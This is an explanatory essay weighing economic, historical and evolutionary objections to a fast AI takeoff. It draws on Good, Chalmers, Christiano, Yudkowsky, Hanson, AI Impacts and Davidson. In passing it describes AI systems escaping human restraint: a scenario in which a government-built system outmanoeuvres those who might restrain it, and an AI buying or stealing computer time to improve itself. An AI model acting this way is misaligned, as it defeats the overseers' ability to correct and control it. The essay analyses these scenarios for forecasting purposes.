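# Economics, diffusion and simultaneous invention as objections to a fast AI takeoff

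## What a fast takeoff is and what the objections deny

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matters little to AI that dominates economic and technical change. A takeoff is fast if it happens too quickly for institutions to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people would then face very large decisions with no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

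Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect AI systems to bring it about by doing AI research. Critics point out that earlier machines mostly improved in small steps, that several inventors often reached the same result at about the same time, and that new tools spread slowly. Economists add that the work nobody has automated holds back the rest. These objections come from different fields and do not all deny the same thing.

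### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for a takeoff. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
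3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that successor, and to each machine after it.
6. So, if every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good left the fourth step unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it, a proviso that Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes in full. The mechanism is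 now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a more capable successor, which then does the same. AI systems already do part of this research, though people still direct much of it.

The six steps don't specify a speed. Chalmers (2010) made this clear in *The Singularity* by stating the timing in the premises. He argued that AI of human level will come "before long", that AI beyond the most intelligent human will come "soon after", and that AI far beyond that will come soon after again. He defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to prevent the research. His argument is therefore compatible with a takeoff that takes a lifetime.

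The steps also leave open the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly, and Good's premises include no such claim about the returns to research.

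Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which does come with a timetable. He quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading proponent of fast takeoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and suppose AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the number of doublings is infinite. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers notes, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. (Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete.)

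### Two ways to measure the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Legislatures can spend two years on a single law, so a takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate may still be too quick for institutions to respond to.

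Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff speed by economic output. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expects a slow takeoff in this sense because he thinks that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a weaker version that is still very useful.

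The word "slow" is misleading, because Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had. World output would double in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year. The two most recent doublings took 23 and 19 years, according to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023).

AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for failures of the test, meaning any doubling that came more than four times as fast as every doubling before it. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because in Davidson's figures each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half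 as long as the one before. This is mild evidence for a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, but the ancient figures are very rough, and the exceptions cluster around farming, the sort of change that believers in a takeoff compare AI to.

### Three claims inside "sudden"

Christiano's summary of the view he opposes holds three claims at once. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat in which Yudkowsky answers the 2018 essay line by line, reproduces it. Weaker systems count for little beside the real thing; whoever builds the real thing gains a decisive advantage; and growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In other words:

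- **Capability jumps.** AI improves in a discontinuity, a jump in a measured trend. The usual way to size one is by the years of earlier progress it equals.
- **One project outruns all others.** The extreme case is a local explosion, in which a single project outgrows the rest of the world combined.
- **The economy changes abruptly.** Output, jobs and prices shift within months or a few years.

Each objection takes aim mainly at one of these claims, and the last two in the table share a target.

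| Objection | Main premise | Claim it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Technologies improve through many small advances | Capability jumps |
| Simultaneous invention | Several groups reach the same result at about the same time | One project outruns all others |
| Slow diffusion | Users take years or decades to adopt a new technology | The economy changes abruptly |
| Economic bottlenecks | The tasks that improve least limit total output | The economy changes abruptly |

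Critics can also use the bottleneck objection to argue against rapid growth in AI capability, because AI research is itself a production process with slow parts.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact and describes how either could be faster. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, so the economy would change slowly while capabilities grew quickly. Or firms might adopt advanced systems much faster than they adopted crude ones, and the economy would then change faster than capabilities. A project can also pull far ahead while progressing smoothly. If two laboratories start level and one's systems double in capability every six months while the other's double every twelve, the first has an eightfold lead after three years.

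### Continuous and still very fast

That last case illustrates the most common confusion in the subject, which is mistaking a smooth process for a slow one. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* lists speed and continuity as separate features for this reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses the example of Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep.

Davidson's forecast shows how a takeoff can be gradual and still fast. In his model, AI takes over tasks progressively, without a jump. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily take over all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year if it tried. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his summary of the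 report, gives a probability of about 50% that takeoff lasts less than three years, about 25% that it lasts less than one year and about 10% that it lasts less than three months. These estimates are conditional on AI able to do every cognitive task arriving by 2100, and Davidson called them unstable.

A simpler calculation shows how steady growth in AI can look like a sudden event in the economy. In this calculation, human output stays constant at 100, AI output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two.

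| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 150% |

Total output first doubles within a single year when it goes from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it rises from about 101 to 200, a factor of 1.98. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a factor of 2, so this takeoff just misses being slow. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, so it would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Someone tracking the whole economy would instead see ordinary growth in year −4 and a doubling four years later.

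The verdict is also sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If human output grows by 3% a year instead of standing still, total output rises by a factor of about 2.2 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow after all. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, the takeoff is comfortably slow, and if it grows fourfold, it is clearly fast. People living through these cases would hardly notice whether the takeoff counted as fast or slow. The assumption that AI and human output simply add up matters more. If each needs the other, AI starts to raise output earlier and the final rise is gentler. The economists' objections concern this dependence.

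Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where a small change in the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, can completely change the outcome. At a factor of 0.999, the reaction dies away, and less than a ten-thousandth of the neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers gradual effects from gradual design changes, but it does not establish that AI research has such a threshold, or that AI would cross it quickly.

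### Is world output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thinks economic output is the wrong measure of a takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he says he wants to forecast when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he calls the point of no return. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but he sees no reason why the two should require the same capabilities or follow them after the same delay. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth rises.

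He gives several ways this could happen. The skills that win political or military struggles might be easier to build than the skills that run a whole economy. A single system that costs a million dollars a day is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser. Speeding up the world economy requires designing and testing products and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power, since Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might also hoard their best systems instead of selling them.

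Kokotajlo adds a historical precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output picked up markedly only around 1850. A commenter on the essay disputed this with population figures, a common stand-in for output before the industrial age. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate, if it had held from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates are nearer 50. So growth was already exceptional while the conquests were under way. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought, though his main argument does not depend on it.

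He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions people face before the point of no return: whether smaller failures have warned them, whether they take the risk seriously, whether many projects share the lead, whether the AI systems differ from one another, and how strange the world has already become. By this definition, output can mislead in either direction. In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might have restrained it. Because it is so expensive, world output still doubles over four years before it doubles over one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test.

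There is still a reasonable case for measuring takeoff by output. Davidson says output is correlated with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, so a sharp acceleration with no other visible cause would be good evidence of AI's effect. Output also has a long record, which allowed AI Impacts to check Christiano's test against history. Nobody has a comparable series for warning or risk awareness. But Davidson grants that output lags behind capability. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. He therefore reports measures of capability first and output second.

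The objections from diffusion and bottlenecks are claims about the economy, so output is the natural measure for them. But output is a poor guide to whether capability is jumping or one project is pulling ahead of the others. Yudkowsky, for example, expects world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world, partly because he thinks regulators and bureaucracies will keep useful AI out of the economy, just as they already keep people from building houses. A critic who shows that AI will spread slowly is therefore supporting one of his premises.

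## How often past technologies improved in jumps

A common argument against a sudden jump in AI capability starts from the history of other technologies. It has two premises:

1. Technologies have rarely improved in large jumps.
2. AI will improve in much the same way as other technologies.

If both premises are true, AI is unlikely to make a large jump. Checking the first premise requires deciding how to measure a jump and collecting long records for many technologies. AI Impacts did this between 2015 and 2020, in a project that Katja Grace led.

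### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt change through Facebook, Quora, a public bounty and an image search for abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The group then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2021) gives results for 38 trends in about 21 areas.

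They measured the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to reach the new record, minus the years that had actually passed since the previous record. If progress stalls for a century and then catches up all at once, the size is zero. They counted a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record obviously departed from it.

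The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which began working in 1858, makes a good example. Until then, ships carried every message across the ocean. The calculation for a message of 140 characters goes like this:

1. The fastest ships averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 3.17 knots in 15 years.
2. The cable carried the message at an effective speed of about 455 knots, which is 441 knots faster than the best ship.
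3. At the ships' rate of improvement, a gain of 441 knots would have taken about 2,087 years.
4. Two years had passed since the last record, so the cable was about 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

This figure, from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, assumes that ships gained the same number of knots every year. If their speed instead grew by a constant percentage, about 1.7% a year, the cable was only about 200 years ahead. That is still a large jump, but other cases are less clear. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was 351 years ahead under the first assumption and about 101 years ahead under the second. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against a curve that allows for this, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

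### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts found ten events that caused a large and robust jump in at least one trend.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
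| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
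| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found jumps more common than she had expected, "though still not that common". She considered much of the data unreliable, but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three events from the list.

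Four of the ten events were faster ways of crossing the Atlantic, and at least two of these have a similar explanation. Aircraft improved for years on short routes, where their speed didn't count toward the transatlantic record. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. By 1919, when aircraft had the range to cross, they were about four times as fast as ships. The missile is a clearer case, because a projectile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was therefore bound to beat the record by a wide margin. As Grace points out, anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

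Some of the other jumps happened because somebody wanted something extreme. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. The owners never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to frighten Parisians, fired a small shell and was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city.

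Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors both followed surprises in basic physics. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and the next year a related material did so above 90 kelvin.

Substantial jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and none of them had a large jump.

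A jump in a record can also mean very little in practice. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took about 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, and it failed after six weeks. For anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been quicker. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) writes that the first version of a technology is usually poor and that rapid improvement follows. He treats the atomic bomb as an exception, because its makers needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to experiment with. He suggests that a state spending billions on AI might similarly skip the poor first version.

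Faster progress often followed a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. But progress can also speed up without a jump. According to Korzekwa, telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards, yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

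### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of an abrupt technology. Over roughly a thousand years, the energy per unit of weight of the best explosives rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and not directly to the chain reaction. The bomb is therefore a doubtful precedent for the view that AI will jump because self-improvement crosses a threshold.

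The jump to nuclear weapons did not obviously make explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the Manhattan Project's costs shared among the first nine bombs. This comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because it includes the whole atomic bomb but only the filling of a conventional one.

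Armies value explosions for their effects, and the post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost of one of those effects, killing people. Even with the Manhattan Project included, the wartime atomic bombs cost roughly the same as firebombing by this measure, and by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. The same invention therefore jumped thousands of years ahead in energy per weight, showed no clear improvement in the cost of an explosion, and made mass killing about ten times cheaper within about five years.

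Penicillin was also seen as a breakthrough, but it caused no large jump in progress against syphilis. Doctors first gave it to a patient in 1941, and American firms began mass-producing it over the next three years. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* examined US deaths from 1916 to 2015 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest drop, equal to five years of progress, came around 1940, before the drug was available. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, and no single year's drop exceeded four years of earlier progress, although case records start only in 1941.

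Penicillin was a large improvement in the treatment of syphilis. The earlier treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, but it took about a year and could poison them. Perhaps only a quarter received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish the course. It did not stand out from the recent trend because the arsenic drugs had also been a great advance on mercury a generation earlier.

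Progress is smoother on some measures than on others, possibly because people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most and there are many small improvements to find (AI Impacts, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*). If so, the overall usefulness of AI should be less prone to jumps than its score on a narrow test. The six smooth performance trends fit this explanation, but six is a small number.

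### What base rate applies to AI?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in technologies and measures that seemed likely to contain them, so the 32% figure is not the chance that an ordinary technology will make a large jump. They describe their results as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no particular reason to favour abrupt ones. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether it had made a jump. He concluded that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps (24% of the list) as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method for copying DNA.

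This is a high rate for a list that nobody compiled with jumps in mind, but Sempere's standard was looser than AI Impacts'. He guessed that a third of his twelve big jumps would pass the stricter test, which would leave four technologies in 50, or 8%. A commenter from AI Impacts said the group had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies, including seven that Sempere rated as plausibly big jumps, and had found large and robust jumps in three. If three in seven of the twelve big jumps passed the stricter test, the rate would be about 10%. Sempere thinks this test excludes real jumps that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

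The best-supported estimate is therefore that about one technology in ten at some point makes a clear jump equal to a century of progress at its previous rate. With a looser standard, it might be one in four. The chance in any particular decade is much lower, and AI Impacts and Sempere both put it at roughly 1%, or 0.1% a year. Long stretches of ancient history pull this average down, but counting only the period since 1800 doesn't change it much. Eleven large and robust jumps in 38 trends over 220 years is about 0.13% a year, and the rate is somewhat higher after adjusting for trends with shorter records.

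AI progress was smooth in the areas the project covered. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, a celebrated neural network, appeared in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. AI Impacts (2018) knew of no compelling argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than the base rate suggested, but noted that many thinkers disagreed. Sempere put the chance of a large and robust jump in AI at about 30%, but said he had no principled way of reaching this number.

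The unit of measurement, years of progress, is a bigger problem than any of these percentages, because ten years of progress is an enormous amount in a field that moves quickly. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret AI project costing $1 trillion at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Spending would have jumped ten-thousandfold, but at the rate AI projects were then growing, that was slightly under four years of progress, too little to count as a substantial jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. Someone can therefore accept the low base rate and still expect jumps in AI that would overwhelm institutions. For recent AI progress, it makes more sense to measure jumps in months.

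Another commenter pointed out that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, even if the standard measures showed no jump. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been on trend at predicting text but jumped ahead at reasoning or writing code. Counting every such ability makes a jump much more likely. If AI had a hundred important abilities, each with an independent 1% chance of a large jump in a given decade, the chance of at least one jump would be 63%. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1%.

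A third commenter doubted that smooth trends are much of a guide to what people who are far behind will experience. The Aztecs did not see European ships improve steadily, though the ships may have done so for centuries. This is a fair point about one project outrunning the others, which can happen without a jump at the frontier.

### Jumps in world economic growth

Economic growth has sped up enormously over human history. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it did so in a few distinct shifts, even though world output combines every technology and the jumps in single technologies might be expected to average out. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled two million years of world output as three growth modes, each with its own constant rate.

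| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks late because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a long transition that was still under way when Hanson wrote. Output was doubling about every 15 years at the time.

Hanson combined the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, using the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. If *a* is above 1, the new mode replaces the old one and growth changes sharply. If *a* is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and growth changes gradually. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry.

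He then estimated how fast output would grow after another shift. Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. For a third ratio, he compared growth under foraging with the growth of animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next mode is faster by one of these ratios, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound), Hanson named smart machines as a possible cause and estimated that the transition would take less than 15 years.

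The projection is very uncertain. A simpler model, which adds up four modes, fits the data almost as well and gives a next doubling time of between two and a half weeks and four years. Hanson also tried to estimate when the shift would come by assuming that the industrial mode would last as many doublings as one of the earlier modes. In his preferred model, this gave 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed.

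AI Impacts found a similar pattern when they searched for precedents faster than Christiano's slow takeoff. They found two, both around the rise of farming, where Hanson's model has a sharp transition. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both analyses rely heavily on the same estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The earliest figures are also very sparse. To judge the period from 10,000 to 4000 BC, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from 15,000 years of slow growth, which implied that a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The period after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years, nearly qualified, but part of that rise was a recovery from two centuries of decline.

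History contains one example of a jump in growth, the transition to farming, and one of a gradual rise, the Industrial Revolution. If the next transition resembled the one to farming, output could go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few weeks, with no four-year doubling in between. A transition like the Industrial Revolution would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

The post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether such a record can tell us anything about AI, and asks what rule allows Hanson to extend the trend. To predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York, people would work out what the explosion does rather than extrapolate from the pace of past economic transitions. One therefore has to understand the causes before knowing whether a trend applies, and by then the trend adds little. In the comments, someone who appears to be Hanson objects that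 the author offers no other basis for estimating rates. The author answers that computer science gives reasons to expect simple AI designs that can plan their way to almost any goal, and sees no reason why the path to the first one should be long.

That answer doesn't give a rate either. But the criticism of Hanson's numbers is sound, because three ratios cannot establish how fast a new kind of economy would grow, especially when one of them concerns animal brains. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This could explain why shifts happen, but not how fast the economy would grow in the next mode. It is also disputable whether separate modes exist, since Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history.

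Growth has sped up greatly before, so the steady rates of the past century are not a safe guide to the future. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* calls this the "ignorance perspective" and gives some probability to explosive growth on that basis alone. It also describes a causal argument. In many standard growth models, output explodes if machines can substitute very effectively for workers, because more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. That argument depends on how well AI can replace human labour, not on the number of past transitions.

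## Whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on past growth rates. It concerns lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. He thinks AI research is about as lumpy as other research, so no single project is likely to leap far ahead of the others. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008 and have disagreed about it since. Christiano later argued separately for gradual progress, based on competition.

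### Hanson's case for small steps

Hanson restated his argument in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. A system that does a wide range of tasks well probably needs thousands of good parts, or modules.
3. Modules improve mostly through many small innovations, and hardly any single change improves them all.
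4. So a project that wants to become much more intelligent has to make a very large number of improvements.
5. The rest of the world is also making such improvements, with far more people and money.
6. So a small project cannot overtake the whole world within weeks unless it finds an advance of unprecedented size and breadth.

Hanson expects machines to do nearly all mental work eventually, and he thinks the world economy may then grow much faster. He doubts that there will be a local explosion, in which one project brings this about alone. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and then threatens the town with it, but real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

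Self-improvement does not alter his conclusion, because better software helps people everywhere write better software. A project gains on the rest of the world only if this feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside it, which depends partly on whether the project's knowledge leaks.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Hanson bases it on research into innovation and on his own nine years in AI research, which ended in the 1990s. In that time he never saw the choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that new architectures have become rarer and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* and, in the comments, agrees with a reader that the works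 Hanson cites support much weaker claims than Hanson makes.

### Would citations reveal lumpy progress?

In 2018, Hanson said he could change his mind if a few papers collected an unusually large share of AI's citations compared with other fields. Researchers cite important papers more often, so unusually lumpy progress should produce this pattern. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year makes fields comparable. Hanson quotes a paper in *Science* which reports that the resulting distribution is the same in most disciplines. He expected AI to fit it too, but gave no figures for AI.

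That regularity is a problem for the test, because disciplines probably differ in how much their best discoveries matter, and citations may be unable to show the difference. Hanson noted that researchers might cite papers according to rank, so that the best paper of the year gets the same share of attention whether it is slightly better than the next or a thousand times better. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. The *Science* paper suggests another explanation, which is that highly cited papers attract more citations, so a paper can pull far ahead of others that were nearly as good.

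A commenter further objected that citations to separate advances could look ordinary even if together those advances produced a leap. The atomic bomb depended on many small advances, none of which produced a nuclear explosion on its own, but together they raised the yield from zero to about 22,000 tons of TNT. The test would also miss anything that a laboratory kept secret. Unusually concentrated citations in AI would be some evidence against Hanson, but an ordinary distribution would be very little evidence either way. Hanson later suggested looking at the value of patents, which would be more direct.

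### The step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that large leaps are possible is human evolution. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If every further gain in intelligence were exponentially harder, the second step should have taken much longer than it did. Yudkowsky later argued that natural selection can't have added very many genes in the time available, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must have produced a far more general intelligence.

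*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a rough comparison in which chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase did nothing remarkable for chimpanzees, but after the second, humans built spaceships. The post also scales evolutionary time to the history of AI research. The step from chimpanzee to human took about 7 million of the last 500 million years, and the same fraction of the time since AI research began in the 1950s is about one year. The post calls this comparison forced.

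Hanson attributes humans' leap past other apes to culture. He thinks human and ape brains differ only modestly, and that at first the difference let humans innovate faster without making them directly better at most tasks. Once a species passes on slightly more discoveries than it loses, it keeps accumulating tools and techniques. A small difference in brains could therefore have an enormous effect, though that effect would still consist of many small innovations. An AI that learns from human writing is already past this threshold, so it would need to cross a different one to repeat the leap.

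Yudkowsky's candidate for a large step is an AI that improves its own mind. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but people could not use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their brains run on. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than people did, but we can't tell from human evolution how much faster.

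Christiano raises a different objection, that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. Technology did little for a chimpanzee's chances of survival, so evolution left some easy improvements unmade. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years but neglects to set up a sales department, then sees sales rise overnight when it does. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should find such improvements along the way. Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting humans for the ability to build nuclear power stations either. It shaped their brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and those brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering.

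Yudkowsky is right that some small design changes can bring very wide abilities. But this is a single case, and the process that produced it wasn't aimed at those abilities. We can infer little from it about whether engineers who are aiming for them would find weaker but useful designs first.

### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is also about how quickly an AI would improve after crossing a threshold. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When Fermi withdrew a control rod far enough, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

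The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without them, each neutron would have produced only 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it produces. An AI that needed new chip factories to improve would have to wait for them to be built, but one that could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on more computers, could use each improvement to start on the next almost immediately.

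Yudkowsky uses the comparison to distinguish three outcomes:

- **Fizzle.** Each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. If results grow only with the logarithm of the effort, even millions of brilliant AI researchers achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion.** AI adds to the growth of the world economy, which gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion.** Each improvement quickly pays for a larger one, and the first system to reach this point leaves everything else behind.

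In Hanson's view, crossing a threshold would not be enough to put one project ahead. The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown for centuries. If better AI makes it easier to build still better AI, every laboratory with a similar system benefits. Yudkowsky's third outcome requires the first system across the threshold to improve so quickly that even a close rival has no time to follow.

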